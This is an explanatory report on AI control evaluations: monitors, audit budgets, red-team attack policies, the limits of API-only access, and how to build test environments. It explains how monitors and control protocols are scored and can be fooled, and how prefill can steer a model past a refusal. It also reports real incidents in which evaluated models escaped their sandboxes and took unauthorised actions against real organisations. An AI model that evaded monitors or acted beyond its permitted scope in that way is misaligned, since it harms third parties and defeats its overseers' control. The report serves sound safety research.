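# Which parts of an AI control evaluation can outsiders run with API access only

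## What is an AI control evaluation, and which parts of it depend on access?

An AI control evaluation tests whether the safeguards a developer puts around an AI model would prevent serious harm even if the model were working against the developer. The safeguards can include software that checks each action before it takes effect, limits on the files and tools the model can reach, and staff who review a share of its work. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) credits them for it.

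A developer can run such a test on its own systems. Most other people can use the model only through an application programming interface (API), a service that takes in text over the internet and sends back the model's output. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports solid academic agreement that deeper access to models and to the organisations behind them allows more outside scrutiny. It also lists matching levels of access to evaluations as an open problem. The parts of a control evaluation need different kinds of access.

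### Control, capability and alignment

A capability test measures what a model can do, while an alignment test measures what it is inclined to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the word "propensities" for systematic tendencies in a model's behaviour. It measures four, including risk aversion and a habit of speaking at length on subjects the model does not understand. Among systems with similar abilities, differences in these tendencies led to predictable differences in task performance.

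A control evaluation assumes that a model is able and inclined to do harm, and tests whether anything would stop it. For example, the model might be a coding agent (a model that works through long tasks with tools and little supervision), and the harm might be damage to the software of the company using it.

METR, a non-profit that assesses AI models, divides the questions similarly, into means, motive and opportunity. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concludes that the agents plausibly had all three for starting a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. The control question, whether an attempt could succeed given the safeguards, falls under opportunity.

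Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, argue that alignment with the developer is sufficient for control but not necessary, since good enough safety measures might also contain a misaligned system. A thoroughly aligned model would not need those measures, but nobody can yet establish alignment with much confidence. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation, in models released up to mid-2025, and found none whose results they could confidently apply to real use. Pistillo and Stix (2025) of Apollo Research, which tests models for hidden misbehaviour, add in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* that failing to find scheming (a model pursuing goals of its own while hiding them) does not prove that there is none. They compare control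 measures to a second parachute, in case the tests miss scheming.

So a control evaluation must measure the model's abilities, even though it doesn't have to determine the model's motives. Pistillo and Stix say a result is valid only if the people playing the adversary are at least as good at defeating the safeguards as the model could be, and the safeguards work at least as well in real use as they did in the test. The first condition requires evidence about the model, such as how well it can coordinate with other models or hold to one goal across different situations. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) adds that testers must have brought out the model's full ability and must have grounds to think it is not sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). If a model hides what it can do, the testers will prepare for too weak an opponent and the safeguards will look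 better than they are.

### How the test works

The format comes from computer security, where a red team attacks an organisation's systems with permission and a blue team defends them. In a control evaluation, the blue team designs the control protocol, the set of rules and checks under which the model may act. The red team simulates an adversary by controlling every untrusted model in the scenario. A model is untrusted if it is capable enough that evaluators assume it might act against its developer. The attack policy is the red team's set of instructions for how the simulated adversary behaves.

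The blue team's main tool is usually a monitor, a model or program that reads another model's actions and scores how suspicious they are. The monitor is often a trusted model, one so weak that nobody thinks it likely to plot. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a simple case in which agents worked on a second task alongside their official one, while another model reviewed their actions and flagged any agent working on the second task. The blue team also has human reviewers, but they are slow and expensive, so they can review only a share of the model's actions. That share is called the audit budget.

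Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 code changes a week and staff have time to read 20, so the audit budget is 2 per cent. The monitor scores every change, and a person reviews the 20 most suspicious. The red team runs 200 simulated weeks, hiding one harmful change in each. In 170 of them, the harmful change ranks in the top 20 and the reviewer rejects it. Safety is therefore 85 per cent, give or take about five points because there were only 200 trials.

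The other half of the result is usefulness, which the blue team measures by having the model work honestly under the same rules. Suppose 900 of its 1,000 changes are good, and reviewers wrongly reject 9 of those. The company keeps 891, so usefulness is 99 per cent. If the evaluation measured only safety, it would be easy to game. The company could report near-perfect safety by giving all the work to a trusted model that produces only 540 good changes, which is 60 per cent usefulness, or by switching everything off.

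The 85 per cent also depends on how well the red team attacked. A careless red team might have succeeded in only 2 of the 200 weeks, and the same safeguards would then have scored 99 per cent.

### The five parts

For the question of access, it helps to divide the evaluation like this:

1. The model under test. Its abilities determine how strong an adversary the red team has to imitate, and its honest work supplies the usefulness figure. The version that matters most may be an internal one that no customer can call.
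2. The simulated adversary, meaning the red team, its attack policy and whatever model carries the policy out. An adversary weaker than the real model makes the safety figure too high.
3. The monitor, including its instructions, the information that it receives and the score at which it raises an alarm. Outsiders can build a monitor of their own, but that is a different object from the one the developer runs.
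4. The task environment: the simulated workplace with its files, tools and assignments, and a way of telling whether harm occurred.
5. The facts about the real deployment. What may the model touch? Which of its actions does the monitor cover, how many people read the alerts, and how fast do they act?

In the invented example, the first four parts produced the 85 per cent. The fifth decides whether the figure describes any actual company.

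### Kinds of access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, distinguishes four kinds of access. Black-box access is the ability to send inputs to a system and study its outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the system's workings, such as the probabilities behind its choice of words, its chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before its answer) or some of its activations (the numbers it computes internally). White-box access adds the rest of the activations, the architecture and the weights, which are the learned numbers that make up the model. Outside-the-box access is separate from these three and covers training data, source code, documentation, logs and other material from the organisation, along with special versions of the model and custom fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen data.

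Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, also count what evaluators know about the model and how long they have with it. They combine the three into levels:

- AL1 gives black-box access before release, including the chain of thought, versions without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and the option of switching off the filters on inputs and outputs. Evaluators also receive basic facts such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and a list of safety measures, and they have at least 20 business days.
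- AL2 adds grey-box tools, among them log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to possible next words or word fragments) and unrestricted fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data. The developer also describes its internal test methods in detail. The minimum time stays the same.
- AL3 adds white-box access, full internal test reports, direct access to the safety filters and more than 20 business days.

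An ordinary customer account provides less access than AL1. Customers get the model only after release, with the filters on, and often with usage limits. Charnock and colleagues say these limits may prevent evaluators from getting statistically significant results. "Black-box access" can therefore mean either AL1 or an ordinary customer account, and a claim that black-box testing is enough for some purpose may assume access that the public does not have.

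The two schemes also file the same items in different places.

| What the evaluator gets | Brundage and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | Grey-box | Grey-box (AL2) |
| Chain of thought | Grey-box | Black-box (AL1) |
| Model without refusal training | Outside-the-box | Black-box (AL1) |
| Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | Outside-the-box | Grey-box (AL2) |
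| All activations | White-box | White-box (AL3) |
| Details of the training data | Outside-the-box | Information, fullest at AL3 |

Some developers sell fine-tuning through an API, which trains a hosted model on the customer's data without giving the customer the weights. Neither "grey-box" nor "outside-the-box" describes this kind of access well, so it is clearer to call it "fine-tuning API access".

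Charnock and colleagues wrote their levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, which limits how useful the levels are for control. AL1 already includes the design of filters and monitors and figures on how well the filters perform. But evaluators get hands-on access to the filters only at AL3, along with the rules on what employees may do with the model. None of the levels covers how many people read the alerts or how quickly they respond, so an evaluator with everything in AL3 could still lack numbers that a control evaluation needs.

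### A model is not a deployment

A control evaluation requires several kinds of access, which don't fit on a single scale from an API account to the weights. The weights belong to one model, while the monitor may be another model, the logs sit in a different system, and a person decides whether to act on an alert. Brundage and colleagues list production versions of a model, monitoring systems and system logs as separate items that an auditor might ask for. They call it an abstraction error to examine one component and draw conclusions about the whole system or organisation.

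The invented example shows how large that mistake may be. Suppose two companies have the same model and the same monitor, which catches 85 per cent of harmful changes. Assume that the model makes one attempt a week and that each attempt has the same, independent chance of being caught. The first company withdraws the model as soon as a reviewer catches something, so a harmful change gets through only if the first attempt succeeds, a 15 per cent chance. At the second company, reviewers reject the harmful changes they find but nobody follows up for ten weeks, and the chance that at least one gets through in that time is about 80 per cent. Customers would receive identical answers from the two companies' APIs, and even someone with the full weights could not tell the companies apart.

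An API account gives a customer access to one real deployment, the public one, including any filters between the customer and the model. For control, the more worrying deployment is often inside the company, where agents may have access to the developer's own code and computers. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm there without being released to the public.

Pistillo and Stix make the same distinction in their advice to American defence and intelligence agencies. They recommend that the agencies first run control evaluations in a "vacuum", a controlled setting away from real operations, and then repeat them under realistic working conditions, beginning with low-stakes tasks and unclassified information. Repeating the evaluations addresses their second condition, that safeguards must work as well in use as they did in the test. An outsider with API access can attempt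 something like the first stage, but the second requires the actual workplace, or at least a reliable description of it.

METR asked for both kinds of access in its study of the four companies. Each company supplied its most capable internal models, with their raw chains of thought, and non-public information on how it used and monitored AI internally. No amount of testing the models would have shown METR how the companies monitored them. An outsider can learn something by building a substitute monitor or task environment, but can learn about a company's actual internal arrangements only from what the company publishes, what it tells an evaluator, and what an evaluator can observe inside the company.

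## What can an outsider see and change through a public API?

A customer of a public API sends the provider a few settings and some text, which includes instructions, the conversation so far and descriptions of any tools the model may use. The provider sends back the model's reply, any requests to use a tool, and metadata such as the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the reply. Everything an outsider does in a control evaluation has to go through this exchange. In late 2026, customers can still build almost any test scenario, but the most capable models no longer return several measurements that a careful evaluator would want.

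### Instructions and tools

The customer writes the system prompt and can include whatever the evaluation needs. Separate prompts can describe the coding agent's job at an invented company, set out the red team's attack policy, or list what a monitor should look for.

Tool definitions matter even more, because the customer's own software runs any tool the customer defines. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* explains that the model only returns a request, for example to overwrite a certain file, and the software carries it out. An outsider can therefore place a complete control protocol between the request and its execution. The software can hold the request, have a monitor score it, pass it to a reviewer and send back a made-up result, all without real files or a real company. Tools that run on the provider's servers would bypass this protocol, so an evaluator should leave them switched off.

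The wording of the prompt can distort the usefulness figure. OpenAI notes that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship from September 2026, is more likely than earlier models to stop and ask a question, and that unclear instructions in the files it reads can make it pause. An agent that keeps stopping will finish less work, for reasons unrelated to the safeguards. OpenAI supplies sample wording that makes the model keep working. An evaluator should probably use it, or at least publish the full prompt.

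Customers could previously force a model to call a particular tool, which guaranteed that a monitor returned its score in a fixed form. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, both released in September, return an error if a customer tries this, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). An evaluator using either model as a monitor has to ask for the score in the prompt and decide in advance what to do if the monitor doesn't return one.

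The prompts and tools that the developer gives its internal agents stay out of reach.

### Repeated samples, temperature and effort

A language model picks each token partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. An outsider can repeat the request to see how often each answer comes up. The safety figure and the monitor's scores both depend on these frequencies. No provider forbids repeating requests, but it costs money.

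Suppose an outsider has GPT-6 Astra score every code change once at the invented company, which makes 1,000 changes a week for 200 simulated weeks. If each score takes 5,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, the 200,000 requests use a billion input tokens and 100 million output tokens. At the prices in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, as of 24 October 2026, the run costs $15,000, or half that if the customer submits the requests as a batch and waits. The run would take about 18 hours on the lowest usage tier listed there, which allows a million tokens a minute, and about half an hour on the highest. Scoring each change ten times would multiply these figures by ten, less any savings on repeated input. A trusted monitor should cost less. Long agent tasks use far more tokens than single scores do, so the rate limits that worry Charnock and colleagues are more likely to be a problem for those tasks.

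Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. A blue team might lower it so that a monitor gives steadier scores, and a red team might raise it to get more varied attacks. OpenAI tells customers of the GPT-6 models to remove the setting whenever reasoning is on. Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for any value other than the default, according to LiteLLM, which makes software for passing requests to many providers. Outsiders lose little, because they can average several scores to get a steady one and vary the scenario to get different attacks. However, they will find it harder to repeat a developer's test exactly if the developer used a non-default temperature.

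Reasoning effort controls how long the model works on a problem before it answers. A test of what the model can do should use the highest level, but the default is often lower. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists "high" as the default for Fable 5.2 and "medium" for Opus 5.5, both below the maximum. An evaluator who keeps the default may therefore be testing a weaker opponent than the model could be.

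Customers can no longer switch reasoning off in some models, including Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the company's new frontier model. Outsiders therefore can't test how much harmful planning these models could do without writing out their reasoning, which a blue team needs to know if its monitor reads that reasoning. Outsiders can still run the test on smaller models such as GPT-6 Luna, but a flagship model may be able to do more planning without written reasoning than the smaller models can.

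### The chain of thought

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic shows customers of its flagship models the raw chain of thought. According to its guide to reasoning models (22 November 2026), OpenAI provides a summary to customers who request one, though some must first verify their organisation with the company. Anthropic stopped returning raw reasoning with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, but it also offers summaries. The Claude API returns the reasoning as an encrypted "thinking block", which the customer cannot read but sends back with the next request so that the model can continue its reasoning.

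An outsider's monitor sees only a summary of the model's reasoning, while a developer's monitor may read the raw text. It is hard to say whether the summary makes the monitor perform better or worse. It might leave out the one incriminating sentence, or it might condense pages of rambling into something a weak monitor can follow. Either way, the outsider has measured a different monitor from the developer's. Charnock and colleagues note that raw reasoning also helps evaluators tell a refusal or a deliberate failure from a real lack of ability. Outsiders lose most of that help when they see only the summary.

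The best substitute for a closed model's hidden reasoning is the reasoning of a model with open weights, which anyone can download. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes the raw reasoning of its open models as meant for analysis and safety research. An evaluator could also ask a closed model to write a plan in its visible answer, but a plan written for a reader may differ from the model's hidden reasoning. Asking for the hidden reasoning may not work, because "reasoning extraction" is one of the categories under which Anthropic's API refuses requests.

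### What log-probabilities are worth

Suppose a monitor must answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a code change looks suspicious. If the API returns log-probabilities, the evaluator can get the probability the model gave to "yes" from one request. This score is continuous, so 0.051 and 0.149 are different scores. Without log-probabilities, the evaluator sees only the word. The usual remedy is to ask ten times and count the "yes" answers, which allows only 11 scores, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

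Those values are also noisy. If the true rate of "yes" is *p* and the evaluator takes *n* samples, the standard error of the estimate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a true rate of 5 per cent and ten samples, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95/10), or about 0.07, which is larger than the rate itself. The evaluator would need 475 samples to reduce the standard error to 0.01.

The noise matters because the reviewer reads only the top of the list. Suppose that each week there are 999 honest changes, each with a true rate of 5 per cent, and one harmful change with a rate of 15 per cent, and the reviewer has time to read 20. Exact log-probability scores put the harmful change first every time. With ten samples per change, about 11 or 12 honest changes will score 0.3 or more by chance, and about 75 more will score 0.2. The harmful change reaches 0.3 only 18 per cent of the time, so the reviewer reads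 it in about one week in five. With 100 samples per change, that rises to roughly nine weeks in ten.

The example makes log-probabilities look more useful than they would be in practice, because real honest changes would have different rates and some would look worse than the harmful one. But the monitor's judgement is the same throughout, so the safety figure drops from 100 per cent to about 20 per cent only because of how the evaluator reads that judgement.

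OpenAI returns no log-probabilities from GPT-6 models when reasoning is on, and GPT-6 Astra can't run without reasoning, so it never returns them. If the same restrictions apply to GPT-6.2 Astra, it doesn't return them either. Anthropic's API has not traditionally offered log-probabilities, and its release notes from late September to 9 November 2026 list no change.

OpenAI's restriction mainly affects untrusted monitoring, in which a copy of the capable model does the checking. A trusted monitor is supposed to be a weaker model, and the restriction doesn't apply to GPT-6 Luna or GPT-6.1 Terra with reasoning switched off. The missing probability would also add little when a monitor reasons first, because the reasoning has usually determined the answer before the monitor writes "yes" or "no", so the probability at that point would be close to 0 or 1. The reasoning varies from one attempt to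 the next, and only repeated sampling captures that variation. An evaluator can also ask for a score from 0 to 100. This takes one request, but models may favour round numbers, so it is worth averaging several scores.

### Prefill and edited histories

Prefill means writing the start of the model's reply and letting the model continue. A red team could use it to begin a harmful action and see whether the model continues or stops. In October 2025, Anthropic still recommended prefill to customers for controlling an answer's format or keeping a character consistent, provided the model was not using extended reasoning. By April 2026, Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) reported that Claude 4.6 and later models did not support it. Fable 5.1 also rejects it.

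Agno, which makes software for building agents, had seen silent failures when conversations ended with a partial reply from the model. Its fix adds a user message at the end. That is sensible for most customers, but an evaluator using this software could believe that the model was continuing its own sentence when it was answering a new message. Anyone running such a test should check the request that reached the provider.

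Some other providers still accept prefill, and LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages* lists DeepSeek and Mistral among them. With the flagship models, an evaluator can instead insert whole messages into the history as if the model had written them, then ask it to continue. This is weaker than prefill because the model starts a fresh reply and can more easily change course.

The providers have begun to restrict edited histories as well. A red team might take an honest transcript, swap one action for a harmful one, and see what the model does next. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* (1 December 2026), the API now checks whether the text before a thinking block has changed. If it has, Fable 5.2 returns an error for every account, unless the customer chooses to drop the reasoning. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI's API drops the reasoning automatically and returns an explanation to the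 customer. The experiment can still run without the earlier reasoning, but the model may behave differently than it would with it.

Anthropic has also tied the thinking blocks of several recent models to the account that produced them. If one research group publishes its transcripts and an unconnected group replays them, the API removes those blocks before passing the transcript to the model.

### Fixed versions

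A safety result applies to one version of a model, so anyone repeating the test needs that version. OpenAI lists a single snapshot of GPT-6 Astra, with no date in its name. AWS, which resells the model, promises in *GPT-6 Astra* to keep it available until at least 8 September 2027. Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, which gives researchers two months to finish testing it.

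A provider can change the service around a model without changing the model's name. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in its release notes that text from three existing models carries a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks the text as machine-made. Such watermarks usually work by biasing which of the likely words the model picks. The effect on a monitor's scores is probably tiny, but the evaluator can't turn the watermark off to check. Evaluators can partly address changes like this by running a fixed set of test questions before and after each study and saving every transcript. Only a downloaded model stays the same for as long as the evaluator keeps the file, though the software that runs it can still change.

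### Filters and terms of use

Providers put filters between the customer and the model. Anthropic runs safety classifiers on Fable 5 that it does not run on Mythos 5, which is limited to approved customers (*Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Some control researchers have complained that filters against cyberattacks also block their work, which requires red teams to describe attacks.

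A provider's filter can inflate the measured catch rate of an evaluator's monitor. Suppose a red team makes 200 attempts, the filter blocks 60, and the monitor catches 119 of the other 140, or 85 per cent. Counting the blocked attempts as catches raises the figure to 89.5 per cent, which could mislead because a deployment inside the company may have no such filter. Anthropic labels refusals and gives a category, so an evaluator can count them separately. Software that retries a refused request on another model without notice is a worse problem, because some of the results then come from the wrong model.

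With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also began running its own monitor as a control measure in a real deployment. The monitor looks for misalignment and raises alerts without delaying the model's work. Simulated attacks by outsiders might trigger it, but outsiders with a customer account have no obvious way to measure how often.

The terms of use also create a risk that is hard to estimate. Anthropic bans distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, and runs classifiers to detect it. A control evaluation that sends thousands of similar requests with edited histories could look like distillation. A researcher would be wise to write to the provider before starting.

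### What the flagships offer

The OpenAI entries below come from documentation dated 24 October to 25 November 2026, and most of the Anthropic entries come from pages dated 10 November to 1 December. The temperature and prefill entries for Fable 5.1 come from LiteLLM. The last column describes an open-weight model run on the evaluator's own machines. A commercial host may offer less for the same model.

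| Feature | OpenAI flagships | Anthropic flagships | Open weights, self-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt and tools | Yes | Yes, but no forced tool use on Fable 5.1 | Yes |
| Temperature | No on GPT-6 Astra | Default only on Fable 5.1 | Yes |
| Reasoning switched off | No | No | Depends on the model |
| Raw chain of thought | No; summary on request | No; encrypted | Yes with gpt-oss |
| Log-probabilities | No on GPT-6 Astra | Not traditionally; no addition announced | Yes |
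| Prefill | Whole earlier messages only | No on Fable 5.1 | Yes |
| Editing text before a reasoning block | GPT-6.2 Astra loses the reasoning | Fable 5.2 returns an error or loses the reasoning | No restriction |
| Fixed version | One undated snapshot | Until Anthropic retires the model | The downloaded file |

The open-weight column shows the most access, but it describes a different model. An outsider can use that model to learn how a type of monitor behaves when it reads raw reasoning. They can only guess whether the same monitor would work on Fable 5.2.

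### Why providers hold features back

Both companies say they protect the reasoning to prevent copying. A written chain of thought shows a student model how to reach an answer, which makes it more useful for training than the answer alone. Log-probabilities would help a copier in a similar way, since they reveal how the model ranked the words it didn't choose. Anthropic describes distillation on an industrial scale, with thousands of fake accounts, and says that editing earlier turns is a common technique for it. It also says the copies can gain a model's abilities without its safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks. The company has a commercial interest in this argument, and outsiders can't check the scale of the problem. But it applied the restriction first to new accounts, where it reports seeing the most abuse, and that is consistent with its stated motive.

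Charnock and colleagues cite 2024 research by Carlini and colleagues showing that log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. The last step of a language model turns an internal list of numbers, typically a few thousand long, into a score for every token in its vocabulary, which is usually much larger. The full set of scores therefore contains information about the length of the internal list. Companies often keep this length, called the "hidden dimension", secret.

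The third reason is misuse, which applies most clearly to filters and prefill. Prefill lets a customer write the opening of a reply, which can sometimes steer a model past a refusal. Charnock and colleagues raise the same concern about evaluators, since someone with a version of the model that never refuses could ask it for help with a real cyberattack.

### The case for giving researchers more

These reasons justify withholding features from the general public, but they are weaker when access is limited to a short list of known researchers. Charnock and colleagues argue for "structured access", in which a company offers deeper tools through an API but keeps the weights. The company can limit the danger with non-disclosure agreements, accounts that expire and records of who did what. They concede that this takes staff time, and that an evaluator who works for several companies might unintentionally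 pass secrets between them.

Companies already have some of the processes they need to give vetted outsiders more access. Anthropic verifies organisations before it lets them use Mythos 5.2. But its programmes serve people who want to use a capable model, for example to defend software, and people who want to study the model need different kinds of access. Approved customers of Mythos 5 got a model without Fable 5's safety classifiers, but they still could not read its raw reasoning.

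Companies' own security needs could also make outside access safer. A developer that worries about theft by its staff, or about misuse of its internal agents, has to build interfaces that stay safe even when the user can't be trusted. Once it has them, giving access to a few dozen outside researchers should add little risk compared with the hundreds or thousands of employees who use the same tools. How soon that will happen is uncertain, and there is no guarantee that companies will give outsiders access to these interfaces.

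Providers could easily restore some features in a limited form. For example, a monitor needs the probability of only one word to score a code change. A provider could return just that probability, rounded to two decimal places, which would reveal much less about the model than a full list of word probabilities. A reviewer would still see a harmful change scored 0.15 before a harmless one scored 0.05.

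## Which test environments can outsiders run themselves?

The task environment depends less on the developer than the other four parts of a control evaluation do. An outsider can build one from free software, run it on their own computers and connect most commercial models to it. It is harder to make the environment resemble a real company and to keep a capable agent from escaping it.

### What an environment has to supply

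The tasks should look like work somebody would pay for, because the usefulness figure means little if the honest work is trivial. Each task also needs a harm the red team can attempt while the agent appears to do its job. At the invented company, the task might be to speed up a billing program, and the harm might be deleting a backup file.

The agent needs tools, such as a command line and a text editor, and a sandbox to run them in, which is an isolated computer or part of one. The evaluator deletes the sandbox after each run and starts the next with a fresh copy, so that nothing one agent leaves behind can help another.

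The software also has to assign models to the roles of honest worker, simulated adversary and monitor, and keep those roles separate. Sometimes another model grades the results. If the attack policy leaked into the monitor's instructions, even a poor monitor would score very well.

The environment must also automatically measure the useful work and check whether the backup file is still there. A program can measure the work by running hidden tests on the finished code. Both checks should examine the sandbox and ignore the agent's account of what it did, because a program that relies on the agent's final answer could count cheating as good work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability.

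An evaluator can't credit the safeguards for every run that ends without harm, because the agent may have bungled the attempt. Suppose the agent fails on its own in 50 of 200 runs, and the monitor catches 120 of the other 150 attempts. Then 85 per cent of runs end without harm, but the monitor caught only 80 per cent of the attempts that would have worked. The evaluator should therefore also run the attacks with the safeguards switched off to see how often they succeed.

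### Connecting an API model with Inspect

AISI and Meridian Labs develop *Inspect*, an open-source framework for evaluating language models. It provides datasets, agents, tools and scorers that an evaluator can combine, along with more than 200 ready-made evaluations. The built-in tools include a command line, Python, a text editor and a web browser. Inspect also handles the differences between providers' APIs, so switching models mostly means changing a name and an API key. Its developers keep adding models, and AISI lists GPT-6.1 Terra among recent additions.

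A control run in Inspect could work like this:

1. Inspect starts a sandbox containing the task's files.
2. It sends the system prompt, the assignment and the tool definitions to the provider's API.
3. The model requests an action. The blue team's code holds the request while a monitor, called through the same API or another one, scores it.
4. If the control protocol allows the action, Inspect carries it out in the sandbox and returns the output to the model. The exchange continues until the agent finishes or reaches a limit.
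5. The scorers check the sandbox, and Inspect saves a log of the run.

The API key can stay outside the sandbox, where the agent can't read it.

Evaluators still have to write or borrow the control protocol in step 3. They can use open environments built for control research, including those in ControlArena, a library that AISI introduced in October 2025. They also need infrastructure that Inspect doesn't include. AISI lists somewhere to run untrusted code, a way to manage and audit calls to providers, and computing power for any models that evaluators host themselves. A small group that uses only API models can probably manage with a rented server.

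Professional evaluators use some of the same software. AISI has helped METR, Apollo Research and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation adopt its open-source sandbox tools. Access to a developer's unreleased models gives these organisations a bigger advantage than the software does.

### Public tasks that developers also report

Developers publish results on some public environments in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025 with Cybench, a set of 40 challenges in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. The system card for Mythos 5 included CyberGym and ExploitBench, which test whether a model can find new security flaws.

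These benchmarks measure capability rather than control, but outsiders can use them to check their setup. If an outsider's agent scores far below the published figure for the same model, something in the setup may be lowering its performance, and an adversary built with that setup would probably be too weak as well. The check works poorly with the three benchmarks above, because Anthropic runs such tests without the filters that Fable 5's customers face. Ordinary programming benchmarks work better because the filters should rarely interfere.

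### Contamination and realism

Public tasks can end up in the data that developers use to train later models, which is called contamination. A model that has seen a task's solution may appear more capable than it is. Contamination can distort a control evaluation in several ways:

- The agent's honest work looks better, since it remembers some of the answers.
- A monitor that remembers the honest solution can notice a harmful change more easily than it could in unfamiliar code, so the safeguards look stronger.
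- The trusted model may appear good enough to do all the work itself. Suppose it produces 540 good changes on new tasks, against 900 from the untrusted model, but memory raises its total to 810 on public tasks. Replacing the untrusted model would then seem to cost 10 per cent of the useful work when the real cost is 40 per cent.

Outsiders can write private tasks of similar difficulty and compare the results with those on the public set. A much higher score on the public set suggests contamination, though the private tasks may be harder. Some benchmark authors also put a unique string in their files, which helps only if developers use it to filter those files out of training data. Publishing full logs makes a study easier to check, but the logs may end up in training data and contaminate the next study.

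Models may also recognise that a workplace is artificial, which could change how they behave there. Making the workplace convincing takes more than realistic files. In April 2026, AISI described an experiment in which it ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

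Even well-funded environments leave out important features of real organisations. AISI built Zero Energy, the simulated network of a fictional research company, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network was small, with no real users, no old systems and no human or AI team responding to incidents. A mistake in its router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra broke into the network in every completed run, but AISI doesn't claim they would do the same at most real organisations.

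An outsider studying a developer's internal deployment doesn't know which internal tools the agents use, how the company stores its code or what its normal work looks like. The normal work affects how well the monitor performs, because an unusual action is easy to find among tidy public tasks but may be hard to find among years of hurried fixes. An outsider can make the honest work in the test messier, but has to guess how messy the company's own work is.

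A provider's filter may stop a run that involves a simulated cyberattack. An outsider might then test a different harm, such as a wrongly approved payment in a fictional accounts department, but the result gives weaker evidence about cyberattacks. After a provider retires a model, researchers can still run a new monitor on its saved transcripts, but they can't see how the model would have responded to a new control protocol.

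### Keeping the test contained

The evaluator is responsible for keeping any attempt at harm from reaching a real person or system, and professional evaluators failed to do this several times in 2026.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations in six of its evaluation runs. It found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 runs after OpenAI reported that its own models had escaped a test and entered Hugging Face's systems. The six runs took place in environments built by Irregular, an outside evaluation company. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

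Anthropic initially considered this more an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models seemed to think that the real systems were part of the exercise. It has since partly withdrawn that explanation, and now says the models' reasoning was biased towards believing they were in a simulation despite considerable evidence against it. It also calls their behaviour reckless. When researchers edited the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident to make the environment more obviously real, the model carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that its original search had missed, which brought the total to seven runs.

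In July, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure what the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, which occurred in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence that the attempts caused real-world harm.

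Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Those are 21 and 3 per cent of runs, but the runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and other material online that later agents found and used. A control evaluation with the same flaw would have a containment problem, and its margin of error would be misleading because the usual calculation assumes that runs are independent.

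AISI attributes the incident partly to its own choices. In several runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to avoid targeting real people, and no monitor watched the runs live. The institute's security team noticed unusual network traffic, and staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert.

### What evaluators should do now

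Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow the practices in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It recommends a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. The sandbox should connect only to the model's API, and evaluators should check this before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox under close supervision, and confirm that each task has a solution.

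The prompt should state the allowed targets and actions as instructions to the model. If someone has misconfigured the network, "You should not access the internet" is still a clear limit, whereas "You do not have internet access" is false and may encourage the model to treat real systems as simulated. A live monitor should alert a person and end the run if the agent goes outside the permitted scope.

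AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations while it made similar changes. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and revised its test design. AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most evaluation work could resume.

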